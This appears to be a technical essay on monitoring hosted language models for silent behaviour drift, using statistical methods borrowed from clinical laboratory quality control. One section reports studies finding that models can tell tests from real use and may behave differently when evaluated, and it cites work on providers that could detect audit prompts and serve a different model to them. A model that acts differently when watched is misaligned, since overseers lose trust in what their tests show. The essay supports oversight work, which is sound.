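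### A creatinine test that passed its controls

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of internal quality control in detecting significant reagent lot shift*, describe what can happen then. On 16 November 2017, staff at a hospital laboratory in Nanjing noticed that several patients' results for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, did not fit their symptoms or earlier results. The controls had passed. A technician had switched to a new reagent lot without checking it first, so staff measured the controls and 20 patients' samples with both lots. Some of the results, in micromoles per litre, were:

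| Sample | Old lot | New lot |
|---|---|---|
| Low control | 135 | 134.6 |
| High control | 449.5 | 445 |
| Patient 2 | 51.7 | 121.1 |
| Patient 10 | 132.1 | 237.3 |
| Patient 20 | 887.9 | 892.1 |

The patients' results rose by 34% on average, while the controls hardly changed. Most of the large errors were at low concentrations, but that does not explain why the low control missed them, because patient 10's concentration was almost the same as the control's. Staff caught the fault before any of the day's 360 reports went out.

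Smaller mismatches are common. *Commutability limitations influence quality control results with different reagent lots* (2011) compared how results for controls and patients' samples shifted across 1,483 changes of reagent lot. The two shifts differed by a statistically significant amount in 40.9% of cases, though such differences are not always medically important. The figure was 37.7% when the control shifted by less than 1 SD and 57.0% when it shifted further, so controls did not reliably show how patients' results had changed, whether the controls shifted a little or a lot.

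The Nanjing pattern could also occur with a hosted model. If a provider made a model more cautious with long, anxious questions about medicines, its answers to a panel of neat one-line questions might not change at all.

### What the requirements mean for prompts

Control prompts should avoid facts that change over time. The right answer to a question about current drug guidance, for example, will change even if the model doesn't. The user also has to keep everything sent with the prompt fixed, including any system prompt, the temperature and the output limit.

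Prompts from a public benchmark resemble a control that matches the calibrator. A developer may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model then improves on those prompts without improving elsewhere. A private panel helps avoid this, but the provider still receives the prompts at every run and could train on them if its terms allow. The user can hold some prompts back and later compare the model's results on them with its results on the prompts already sent.

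The counterpart of a medical decision point is the boundary between two behaviours. Suppose the model refuses a prompt with probability *p*, and a silent change adds a small amount *d* to the log-odds of refusal, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The refusal rate then rises by about *p*(1 − *p*)*d*. Over *n* responses, the measured rate has an SD of √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*], so the size of the shift in SDs is about

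*d*√[*np*(1 − *p*)]

This is largest when *p* is 0.5 and disappears as *p* approaches 0 or 1. For *d* = 0.5 and 100 responses, the exact figures are:

| Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Shift in SDs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 15% | 1.8 |
| 2% | 3.3% | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.2 |

Boundary prompts make results noisier, but they increase the signal by more than the noise. The border inputs in B3IT use the same effect for single tokens.

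To find boundary prompts, a user could send each candidate 20 times and keep those that the model refuses between 20% and 80% of the time. The user then has to measure the baseline with fresh runs, because some prompts will have landed in that range by luck.

A few extreme prompts are still worth keeping, much as a laboratory keeps a control at a second concentration, because the calculation assumes that a change affects every prompt equally, which may not be true. If a model answers a dangerous request that it has always refused, that one response is worth investigating.

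### Replacing prompts and resetting the mean

Control prompts need replacing when they leak or become dated, or when an update makes the model always refuse a boundary prompt. The user should then run the old prompts and their replacements together, as laboratories do with old and new control lots. Ten runs on ten different days give a first estimate of each new prompt's mean, but the standard error is 1/√10, or about 0.32 SDs, so the estimate could be wrong by half an SD. Giannoli and colleagues recommend updating the values after a few weeks.

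The worst time to replace the panel of control prompts is the day the provider releases a new model version, because the user could not tell whether the new prompts or the new version had caused a shift in the results. Replacing a quarter of the prompts at a time would be safer than replacing them all at once.

A new model version raises the separate question of whether to accept the new mean. Laboratories often face the same question when they change reagent lots. In the records that Wang and colleagues examined, 57 of 88 lot changes shifted the control results by more than 1 SD, and 22 shifted them by more than 3 SD. Resetting the mean prevents the false alarms that would follow, but it can also hide a real fault.

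*Missed detection of significant positive and negative shifts in gentamicin assay* (Koerbin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a fault in an Australian laboratory's test for gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage hearing and kidneys at high doses. In October 2016 the laboratory introduced a revised test with an incorrect correction factor from the manufacturer, which made patients' results about 20% too low. Controls repeatedly fell below the lower limit, but staff only kept watch because they had taken the limits from another company's test and were waiting to see whether to widen them. An outside quality-checking scheme also showed the bias, but it looked like a possible "matrix effect", a quirk of the control material. The fault lasted until a recall five months later, though doctors who reviewed the cases reported no harm to patients.

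Poor commutability can hide faults, and it can also become an excuse for ignoring real ones. Before resetting a baseline after an update, a user should read a sample of the old and new responses and decide whether the difference is acceptable.

### Harada's hardness panel

*A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models* (Harada, 2026) is the most direct attempt to build control material for a hosted model. On 25 March 2026, Harada ran 190 trials on ChatGPT 5.4 through the ordinary consumer app, to test what patients and clinicians use. The app did not let Harada set the temperature or see the exact model version.

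In each trial, the model had to imagine two named things as solids of the same size and choose the harder one, meaning the one more resistant to denting and scratching. It also had to give a confidence score from 0 to 100. Ten of the items were materials, from marshmallow to steel, and served as anchors. The other five were the words life, kindness, silence, justice and death, chosen because they come up in conversations about sensitive subjects such as end-of-life care.

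Harada turned the choices into a scale with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item *i* a score *β*ᵢ and sets the probability that the model picks *i* over *j* at

1 / [1 + exp(*β*ⱼ − *β*ᵢ)]

The scores were then rescaled so that marshmallow was 0 and steel was 100. Death scored 87, between porcelain and steel, and life scored 6.

When Harada repeated 64 pairs, all of them gave the same winner. Rewording the prompt in clinical Japanese, poetic Japanese or plain English changed the winner in none of 36 pairs. Changing the prompt family, the broader framing of the task, reversed the winner in 3 of 36. Harada concludes that the prompt is part of the instrument and needs version control. A model running on a local machine gave the same winner in only 58 of 64 repeated pairs and rated polycarbonate harder than steel. The panel can therefore at least expose obviously odd answers.

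The study covered one model in one session. Harada did not rerun the panel after an update and says the study does not demonstrate drift detection. Agreement within a session also reveals little about the day-to-day variation in answers, which a control chart requires.

The near-perfect consistency is a weakness as well as a strength. On average, the fitted model gave the observed choices a probability of about 99%, so most pairs were far from the boundary and only large changes would alter the choices. Because every choice fitted a single ranking, the data show the order of the materials but hardly anything about the distances between them. Neighbouring materials among the eight from oak to porcelain are 4.8 to 6.2 points apart, but this nearly even spacing probably comes more from the fitting method and the choice of pairs than from ChatGPT.

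An earlier pilot that Harada reports gave quite different values for the same words:

| Word | Main run | 95% interval | Earlier pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | 6 | −1 to 9 | 25 |
| Kindness | 14 | 4 to 17 | 1 |
| Silence | 21 | 12 to 24 | 50 |
| Justice | 76 | 72 to 84 | 64 |
| Death | 87 | 85 to 88 | 80 |

All five pilot values fall outside the main run's intervals, and life and kindness swap places. Harada does not present the pilot as a repeat of the same panel, so the gap could come from different items or wording, or from a change in ChatGPT. Either way, the intervals are much too narrow to serve as control limits.

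Nobody has tested whether models whose hardness ratings shift for words such as "death" also treat patients differently. Researchers could run the panel on several models, have clinicians rate the same models' replies to messages about self-harm, and check whether the two sets of results correlate. There is no obvious reason to expect that they would. A model could become as sycophantic as GPT-4o did in April 2025 and still rank silence below oak in hardness. Harada accepts that the scale is an artificial metaphor without clinical validation, and proposes replacing it with scales such as urgency or the threshold for escalating a case.

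For now, an alarm from the hardness panel would show only that something had changed, and identity tests can detect change with more sensitivity. The panel's format is more useful than its scale because forced choices need no judge, anchors with a known order catch gross faults, and archived prompts make later comparisons possible.

### Checking the judge

Many behaviours don't fit a forced choice, so users use an LLM judge instead, but the judge can change too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score the same research proposals. The new Qwen was about 0.3 SDs more lenient than the old one. The new Gemma was stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones, so most of the change didn't show in the average.

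The new Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal, so someone who read a few would have noticed nothing wrong. A judge like this could look stable on a control chart, because scores that hardly vary rarely break a rule. Users should therefore chart the spread of the judge's scores as well as the mean. Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge with about 200 calls before adopting it. If only the average has moved, the user can adjust for it. If the ranking of items has changed, the old items need rescoring. If the scores have bunched together, the judge is unusable for that task.

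A silent change cannot be checked in advance, so the user has to keep rescoring archived responses. Detection depends on how many responses are archived and how often they are rescored. *Who Drifted* replaced one Gemini judge with another that scored slightly higher, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 archived responses, one of them rescored for every five new items, the monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 archived responses, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Rescoring too rarely can also cause the monitor to attribute a change in the judge to the product. After a larger, artificial shift towards harsher scores, the monitor with 50 responses made this error in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset, while the monitor with 200 never did.

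Rescoring covers only the judge. To check the rest of the pipeline, the user can send the same control prompts to a frozen open-weight model, with its weights, software and hardware all unchanged. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) used a similar pairing, GPT-4o mini through its API and Llama 3.1 8B on a local machine, to measure how much each varied under ordinary conditions. For monitoring, the comparison would work like this:

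| Archived responses, rescored | Frozen model's new responses | Hosted model's new responses | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Shifted | The hosted model |
| Shifted | Shifted | Shifted | The judge |
| Steady | Shifted | Shifted | The user's own prompts, settings or software |

The table assumes one fault at a time. A judge might also change only in how it treats the hosted model's writing style, so the archive should include that model's responses.

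### When the model recognises the test

Models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions about which was which. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each closed family the newest model scored highest. The paper also cites 2025 work in which the best model reached 0.83, reports of Claude models remarking unprompted that a situation looked like a test, and experiments in which altering a model's internal signs of test awareness changed its safety-related behaviour.

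These scores measure what models can do when asked directly, not how often they think about it unasked or act on it.

If a model behaves differently in tests than with real users, the control prompts are not commutable, and a chart can miss real drift or show drift that users don't experience. The model might become less careful with real users while behaving as well as before on the panel. Or a new version might recognise the panel more often and refuse more of it, which would look like a change in caution even though nothing had changed for real users.

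One way to make control prompts look like real requests is to take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that this doesn't remove every clue. Models judged conversations differently depending on which model had written the original replies, even after up to nine messages were rewritten. They recommend using conversations from the same model family as the model under test. A company with its own product can use its own logs, if its users have agreed.

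The provider might also recognise the panel. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a dishonest provider could watch for known benchmarks or repeated prompts and serve the genuine model only for those. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates that, in a fairness audit of 400 queries, altering two answers could hide a disparity one percentage point above the permitted level. Both papers analyse what a provider could do and are not evidence that any provider has done it.

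Zhu and colleagues avoid repetition by sending each ordinary-looking question once, but a control prompt is by definition one that the user sends repeatedly. A compromise is to draw each run's prompts at random from a large pool of similar ones. The loss of precision can be small. Suppose the average refusal rate in the pool is 50%, with an SD of 20 percentage points between prompts, and each run sends 50 prompts once. The measured rate has an SD of √[(0.25 − 0.04)/50], or 6.5 percentage points, if every run uses the same 50 prompts, and √(0.25/50), or 7.1 percentage points, if each run uses a fresh draw. The loss is much larger if the pool mixes prompts that the model always refuses with ones it never refuses. A weekly run without any repeats would also use up 2,600 prompts a year.

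### Averages over real users

Patient-based quality control avoids commutability problems because the laboratory tracks the average of patients' own results and uses no control material. In Nanjing, the daily median for creatinine had stayed between 61 and 70 for a month, then jumped to 102 with the faulty reagent.

Giannoli and colleagues advise leaving out very abnormal results and results from wards with unusual patients, such as dialysis and intensive care, to keep the average steady. If results have a standard deviation of *s*, the average of *N* of them has a standard deviation of *s*/√*N*, which sets the control limits. The method costs little and runs continuously.

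A moving average of 100 patients' results would have caught an earlier fault that made gentamicin results 15% to 20% too high at Koerbin and colleagues' laboratory. The laboratory's controls had given ten warnings, but these cleared on repeat testing. The outside scheme compared the laboratory mainly with others that used the same faulty reagent. When the researchers later calculated the moving average, they found that it crossed its limit on 20 March 2016, about two months before the manufacturer's recall. But it missed the later fault that made results 20% too low, because gentamicin levels vary so much between patients that the limits lay 40% either side of the mean.

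The other weakness is that the patient population changes. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad list the season, patients' ages, referral patterns and the share of inpatients among the factors that can shift the average even when the analyser hasn't changed. Some newer methods predict each result from the patient's characteristics and chart the difference between the prediction and the measurement. In one comparison on six tumour markers, a neural network reduced the number of patients affected before an error was detected by an average of 62% at the same false alarm rate.

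For a hosted model, the counterpart is an average over live traffic, such as the daily share of requests that the model refuses. Providers can calculate it, and so can companies that log their product's conversations. It has the same weakness. Suppose a model refuses 10% of medical questions and 1% of other requests. If medical questions make up 10% of traffic, the overall refusal rate is 1.9%. If a news story about a drug raises their share to 30%, the rate nearly doubles to 3.7%, although the model has not changed.

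The user can correct for this by calculating a rate for each topic and weighting the topics by their shares in the baseline period. Separate rates also reveal faults limited to particular topics. In *Who Drifted*, a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected a mild decline in one topic that a monitor pooling all topics never detected.

The correction is incomplete because the mix also changes within a topic and users react to the model. After a refusal, people may stop asking or rephrase the question, which can produce a second refusal. The judge can also lose agreement with human raters when the kinds of cases it grades change, even if the judge itself stays the same (*PromptOps*, 2026).

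Laboratories also retest stored patient samples, which keeps the patients constant. Giannoli and colleagues accept a repeat result if it is within 2.8 SDs of the first. The SD of the difference between two measurements is √2 times that of a single measurement, and 1.96 × √2 is about 2.8, so 95% of repeats should pass if nothing has changed. A company could save a sample of real requests, with its users' permission, and resend them every week. These requests would be about as commutable as control prompts can get, and a change in the mix of users could not affect the results. They would become less typical as users' habits changed, and the company would then have to replace them, with the same overlap between old and new sets as for any other lot.

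## Setting limits for model behaviour and counting false alarms

Once the control prompts are ready, the user has to decide how far a result can move before it triggers an alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* divides monitoring into three steps: define a score, estimate how it normally behaves, and apply a rule that detects lasting departures. The refusal rate is a convenient score for illustrating these steps because each response is either a refusal or not.

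### A control chart for a refusal rate

Suppose a user sends 200 control prompts once a day and the model normally refuses 10% of them. If every response has the same 10% chance of being a refusal, independently of the others, the binomial formula gives the SD of the daily rate:

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 200) = 0.0212, or about 2.1 percentage points

The 3-SD limits are then 3.6% and 16.4%, so the 1_3s rule gives an alarm at 7 or fewer refusals, or at 33 or more.

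Suppose a silent change raises the true refusal rate to 15%. An average run has 30 refusals, which is still inside the limits, so the rule gives an alarm in only about 30% of runs. The average wait for an alarm is 3.3 days, and there is a 16% chance that five days pass without one.

Adding the 2_2s rule helps. With one result per run, the rule raises an alarm when two runs in a row have 29 or more refusals, or when two in a row have 11 or fewer. After the change, 61% of runs exceed the upper limit. The table also includes approximate figures for a CUSUM chart with the usual settings, an allowance of 0.5 SDs and an alarm limit of 5 SDs.

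| Procedure | Average runs to a false alarm | Average runs to detect a rise to 12% | Average runs to detect a rise to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1_3s | 290 | 27 | 3.3 |
| 1_3s with 2_2s | 240 | 20 | 2.7 |
| CUSUM | 450 | 11 | 3.3 |

The CUSUM chart detects the small rise more than twice as fast as the 1_3s rule, but it is no faster at detecting the large one. Running both would cover large and small changes and would cause a false alarm about every 180 runs at worst.

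The 1_3s rule gives false alarms in 0.34% of runs, slightly more than the 0.27% (one in 370) that a normal distribution implies. Refusal counts are skewed when the refusal rate is low, so unusually high counts are more common than unusually low ones, and about six in seven false alarms are on the high side. The skew is stronger for rarer behaviours.

A user who relies on the 1_3s rule alone would need about 740 prompts instead of 200 to reach laboratories' 90% detection target in a single run. All these figures depend on the binomial formula, which can be wrong in either direction.

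### Why the real spread differs from the formula

The formula assumes that every prompt has the same chance of a refusal, but prompts differ. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation in a model's score into two parts. Data noise arises because a different set of questions would have been easier or harder. Prediction noise arises because the model answers the same question differently each time. The binomial formula includes both, but a user who sends the same panel every day sees only prediction noise. If the model refuses prompt *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the SD of the refusal rate on a fixed panel of *n* prompts is

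√[Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)] / *n*

Suppose the model always refuses 10 of the 200 prompts, refuses 20 half the time and never refuses the other 170. The average rate is still 10%, but the SD is only 1.1 points because 180 of the prompts never vary. The correct 3-SD limit is 13.4%. If a silent change makes the model always refuse 10 prompts that it used to answer, the rate rises to 15%. The correct limit detects this in 94% of runs, while the binomial limit of 16.4% detects it in only 13%.

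Reusing the same prompts therefore makes a panel more sensitive, and Wang's work on benchmarks shows how large the gain can be. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by at least 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant, if the analysis ignores that both models faced the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem, and averaging several answers to each, reduces this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. But a shift on a fixed panel shows only that the model has changed on those prompts. Repeating the panel cannot show whether the model now refuses more requests in general, because repetition does not reduce data noise.

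The real spread can also be larger than the formula implies if something affects all the responses in a run together. Server load could do this, and so could an LLM judge that is stricter on some days. If such a shared cause makes the true refusal rate vary with an SD of 2 points, the total SD is √(2.1² + 2²), or 2.9 points, and limits based on the binomial formula give a false alarm every 35 runs. Using more prompts would raise the false alarm rate, because it shrinks the calculated SD but not the shared variation. With 2,000 prompts, a third of good runs would fall outside the calculated limits.

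It is unclear how much hosted models vary in this way. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, sent one pinned version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They found no lasting drift, but they did find daily and weekly rhythms that accounted for about 20% of the variance in the averages of ten scores. They suggested server load as a possible cause.

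Their figures give only weak support for these rhythms. Individual scores had an SD of 0.26, so averages of ten independent scores would have a variance of 0.26²/10, or 0.0068, even with no rhythm. The variance implied by their results is about 0.0069, so a rhythm could explain almost none of it. They also tested about 88 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, and found six that looked significant, when about four would be expected by chance.

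*Agents of Discovery* (2025) reran GPT-4.1 with one prompt over five days, including a weekend. Responses were faster at the weekend, presumably because the service was less busy, but average scores stayed fairly stable. Still, spreading measurements evenly over at least one full week, as Tschisgale and Wulff advise, takes little extra effort and protects the user if performance does vary over the week.

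Successive runs may also resemble one another, for instance because a shared cause lasts several days. This particularly affects rules that combine runs. On a stable model with independent results, a result above the upper 2-SD limit is followed by another about 2% of the time. If successive results have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to about 18%, so 2_2s gives false alarms roughly eight times as often.

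The user can solve all these problems by running the whole panel repeatedly while the model appears stable and calculating the SD from those results. The formula for a fixed panel is still useful as a check. If the measured SD is much larger than the one from the formula, the runs probably have a shared source of variation that is worth looking for.

### How many baseline runs are enough

An SD measured from a few runs is uncertain. With the laboratory minimum of 20 runs, the estimate is typically off by about 16%. If it is 20% too low, limits set at 3 SDs are actually at 2.4 true SDs, and false alarms come on average every 61 runs instead of every 370.

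The number of baseline observations needed to set limits depends on the chart and on the guarantee the user needs. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) covers research on this problem in factories. Based on a simulation study, Quesenberry recommended at least 300 observations before fixing limits for a chart of single results. Albers and Kallenberg showed that about 40 could be enough if the limits include a correction for the uncertainty. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) recommends at least 100 baseline samples for its own CUSUM chart when the user needs a firm guarantee on false alarms.

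According to the review, an acceptable average can also hide bad individual charts. If many users each collect 20 runs, some will have limits that are too tight and others limits that are too wide, and none can tell from the baseline alone which they have.

Collecting 300 daily runs would take ten months, by which time the provider may have replaced the model. A more practical plan is to run the panel three times a day for two weeks, which gives 42 runs at different hours and on every day of the week. The user can then widen the limits to allow for the uncertainty of a short baseline. If results are independent and normally distributed, limits at about 3.5 estimated SDs after 20 runs, or 3.2 after 42, bring the average false rejection probability back to 0.27%. Wider limits slow detection, so a longer baseline is still better if the model stays in service long enough.

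### The KAISEN threshold sweep

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) measured how the choice of alarm limit affects detections and false alarms. They studied clinical risk models, which predict outcomes such as sepsis, and all their patients were synthetic. They used a CUSUM chart to monitor the gap in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes.

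Each trial had 40 time windows of 1,200 patients. The first 8 windows set the baseline, and from window 20 the researchers made the model miss more and more true cases in the disadvantaged group. They ran 48 trials, covering 16 diseases with three independently generated patient populations each. They tried three alarm limits, set as multiples of the baseline standard deviation.

| Alarm limit | Shifts detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Trials with a false alarm | Average windows between false alarms |
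|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 SDs | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 11 | 10 |
| 6 SDs | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 5 | 21 |
| 8 SDs | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 3 | 52 |

Doubling the limit removed four-fifths of the false alarms but resulted in three fewer detections. It also roughly doubled the average detection delay, and that average understates the slowdown because it excludes shifts that the chart never detected.

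With the alarm limit at 6 SDs, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three populations, and 7 of the 8 missed shifts came from another. This second population had the noisiest baseline, which gave it the highest limit. Roy and colleagues conclude that a limit tuned on one population may not work on another, and they recommend no default.

The short baseline probably caused many of the false alarms. The chart's allowance was 0.005, about a tenth of an SD, but a mean estimated from 8 windows is typically off by about a third of an SD. If the estimated mean is that much too low, the CUSUM total rises by about a quarter of an SD per window even though nothing has changed. Anyone who monitors a hosted model with a short baseline and a small allowance should expect the same problem. The detection rates are of little use for predicting performance on hosted models, because they depend on the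 size of the shift that the researchers chose to plant.

### Twenty behaviours every day

A company might track 20 behaviours, such as refusals, flattery and made-up citations, each with its own chart. Testing each behaviour once a day produces 7,300 results a year. About 20 of these (0.27%) would be false alarms with 3-SD limits, and about 330 (4.55%) with 2-SD limits.

If the provider makes two important changes a year and the charts catch both, about one alarm in 11 is real with 3-SD limits and about one in 167 with 2-SD limits. Westgard compares false alarms in quality control to false fire alarms. People who have responded to one are slower to respond to the next alarm, even if there is a fire.

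The simplest remedy is to rerun any panel whose result is beyond 2 SDs, and raise an alarm only if the second result is beyond the same limit. This would cut the 330 false alarms to about 8 a year, fewer than 3-SD limits give. It would also detect the rise from 10% to 15% in 37% of runs instead of 30%. It would require about 330 extra panel runs a year, under 5% of the total. The repeat should come a few hours later, because a temporary problem could affect two runs made back to back. A repeat can also wrongly dismiss a real alarm, as happened at the Australian laboratory whose gentamicin controls gave ten warnings before a recall.

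Another approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged behaviours that have not really changed. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure puts the day's *m* p-values in order from smallest to largest and finds the largest *i* for which

*p*₍ᵢ₎ ≤ *iq*/*m*

where *q* is the false discovery rate the user will accept. It then flags the *i* behaviours with the smallest p-values. For 20 behaviours and *q* = 5%, the thresholds are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and so on. If the three smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.0045 and 0.007, the procedure flags all three, although none would break a 3-SD limit.

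The procedure is therefore most useful when a change moves several behaviours at once, as a new system prompt might. It helps much less when nothing has changed. Every flag is then false, and the chance of at least one on a given day is 5% if the behaviours are independent. A user who checks daily would see a false alarm on about 18 days a year, against 19 with separate 3-SD limits. Reducing that number substantially requires a much smaller *q*.

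### Charts based on p-values

Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Statistical process control via p-values*, propose plotting each run's p-value instead of its score and giving an alarm when the p-value is at or below a chosen level *α*. The user can choose whatever test suits the behaviour, such as an exact binomial test to handle the skew in refusal counts. The user also doesn't have to redraw the limits when the number of prompts varies between runs.

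The method limits how often a stable model triggers false alarms. If each p-value is valid whatever the earlier results were, the average run length on a stable model is at least 1/*α*, or 370 runs for *α* = 0.0027. If the runs depend on one another in some unknown way, it is still at least (1 + 1/*α*)/2, or about 186 runs. Nguyen and Wang prove similar bounds for the wait until the second, third or any later false alarm. These bounds all require valid p-values, so a test that underestimates the spread would still cause too many false alarms.

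Nguyen and Wang show that doubling an ordinary moving average of p-values makes it a valid p-value, which the average alone is not. The doubled average reacts slowly. With a weight of 0.2 on the latest run and an average starting at 0.5, it would need 27 runs to fall below 0.0027 even if every p-value after the change were zero. They also describe other averages that respond faster to a single very small p-value. For small lasting shifts, a CUSUM chart with limits from a good baseline is usually the better choice.

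### A cheap test that triggers the full panel

With 200 prompts for each of 20 behaviours, a full run needs 4,000 responses, or about 1.5 million a year if the user runs it daily. The user can reduce this by running an identity test every hour and sending the full panel only when the test detects a change. Hourly tests cost at most a few dollars a year with either the log probability tracking of Chauvin and colleagues or the token-based method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*.

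If the identity test has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, 8,760 hourly checks would trigger the panel about nine times a year when nothing had changed. Those nine runs would produce 180 behaviour results, with fewer than one false alarm on average at 3-SD limits. Adding a weekly routine run brings the total to about three false alarms a year, compared with 20 for daily runs, and uses about a sixth as many prompts. The user could use some of the saved prompts to repeat the panel several times after each trigger, when a real change is more likely.

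The weekly run is necessary because an identity test can miss changes that matter. A new filter on medical questions would not affect the reply to the letter "x", and a change in a company's app would not affect it if the test uses the API. Harmless changes, such as new hardware, will trigger some panel runs that find nothing. Those runs are still useful because they show that the change probably had little effect on the behaviours on the panel.

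### Faults that affect only some requests

A fault's effect on the average is proportional to the share of requests it affects. In the worst hour of the Claude routing fault in 2025, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. If a similar fault made a model refuse 40% of the affected requests instead of 10%, the overall refusal rate would rise only to 14.8%, which the 1_3s rule would detect in fewer than a third of runs. The Claude fault affected only 0.8% of requests when it began. Even if a model refused all of them, the overall rate would rise only to 10.7%, and a CUSUM chart would take about 80 runs to give an alarm.

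These figures apply only if each prompt has its own chance of reaching a faulty server. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a whole run could land on one server. About one run in six would then show a refusal rate of 40%, 14 SDs above the mean, and the rest would look normal. The 1_3s rule would easily catch the abnormal run, but a repeat would probably reach a healthy server and clear the alarm. It is therefore useful to record alarms that clear on repeat, because several large ones within a few weeks suggest an intermittent fault.

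Several partial faults are even harder to recognise when they occur together. Anthropic said that the three Claude Code changes of 2026 each affected a different part of its traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and developed more sensitive ones.

A change limited to one topic is diluted in the same way, but the user can make it easier to detect by charting each topic separately. If 20 of the 200 prompts are about medicine and the model begins to refuse 60% of those instead of 10%, the overall refusal rate rises to 15%. A single chart for all the prompts detects this about 30% of the time, while a separate chart for the 20 medical prompts detects it 99% of the time. Ten such charts, one per topic, would together give a false alarm in about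 2.4% of runs, so they need the same remedies as any other large set of charts.

*An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) describes a method for models that predict numbers, such as electricity prices, when only a limited number of predictions can be checked. The method checks some predictions near earlier large errors and others in areas it has not checked recently. An EWMA chart then tracks the average of the few largest errors, which a local fault changes much more than it does the overall average. A user of a hosted model could similarly send extra prompts on topics where the model's answers have recently shifted and rotate the rest of the panel through the other topics. The extra prompts need their own baseline, because a panel concentrated on suspect topics will show more refusals even if the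 model has not changed.

### Choosing the allowable change

The user should set the allowable change based on the consequences of a shift, before looking at what the panel can detect. For example, if a health information service receives 10,000 questions a day, each extra percentage point of refusals leaves 100 more questions a day unanswered. If its staff can answer 500 more questions a day themselves, the allowable rise is five points. The allowable fall may be smaller, because a model that refuses less might start answering dangerous requests.

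The next step is to compare the allowable change with the SD. Five points is 2.4 SDs on the 200-prompt panel, or a sigma of 2.4 in laboratory terms. That is too low for any of the Barcelona hospital's start-up rules to reach 90% detection. The service can send more prompts or accept an average wait of 3.3 days for the first alarm, during which about 1,650 people are turned away unnecessarily.

The allowable change also sets the CUSUM chart's allowance, which is half that change, or 2.5 points for a five-point rise. The alarm limit then follows from the acceptable average run length on a stable process, as Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) explain in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*. With an alarm limit that keeps false alarms about as rare as under the 1_3s rule, the chart detects a rise to 15% in about 2.5 runs instead of 3.3, but takes nearly twice as long as the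 usual settings to detect a rise to 12%. This is a good trade-off for a service where two-point rises do not matter.

A very large panel has the opposite problem. With 5,000 prompts the SD is 0.4 points, so a 3-SD limit would give alarms for rises of 1.3 points, which nobody needs to investigate. The user can instead base the limit on the allowable change. A limit at 14.4% would detect a true rate of 15% in 90% of runs without giving alarms for most smaller shifts.

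*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a test that combines a few human labels with many automatic ones and raises an alarm only when there is enough evidence that a model's error rate has passed the permitted level. In one experiment with a question-answering model, the error rate passed that level at step 280 and the alarm came at about step 500, about 30 steps sooner than with the comparison method. False alarms stayed below the 15% target throughout. The delay of about 220 steps suggests that users of such a test should set the permitted level somewhat below the level where real harm begins.

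### Rolling baselines

Some monitoring tools compare each result with the average of recent ones. With this rolling baseline, the user does not have to decide when to reset the mean, but slow drift can go undetected because the average moves with it.

For example, a refusal rate that starts at 10% and rises by 0.05 points a day will reach 20% after 200 days. The mean of the previous 30 days lags by about 15 days, so a new result is typically only 0.8 points, or 0.4 SDs, above it. A 1_3s rule with this rolling mean would give about one alarm in the 200 days, which staff could easily dismiss as false. A CUSUM chart with a fixed baseline would give an alarm after about six weeks, when the rate reached about 12%.

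According to Franck and colleagues, quality control usually compares results with a target or with a mean estimated from a separate baseline period, whereas machine-learning work on drift often uses the average of all observations so far, including the latest. It does this even in a method that is mathematically a CUSUM chart. This average moves more slowly than the average over a 30-day window, but it still moves towards the drifted values.

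Resetting the baseline after every alarm can have the same effect in larger steps. Three successive rises of four percentage points might each seem acceptable, but together they more than double a refusal rate of 10%. The user should therefore keep the first baseline permanently and compare each proposed baseline with both the first and the most recent one. Adding early runs to a short baseline is reasonable, provided the user stops on a date fixed in advance.

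### What to do after an alarm

The first step is to repeat the run a few hours later in new conversations, keeping the original result on record. If the shift persists, the user should rule out faults in their own pipeline, using the archived responses and the frozen open-weight model. Checking a log of the user's own changes, such as a new version of the software that calls the API, is often quickest.

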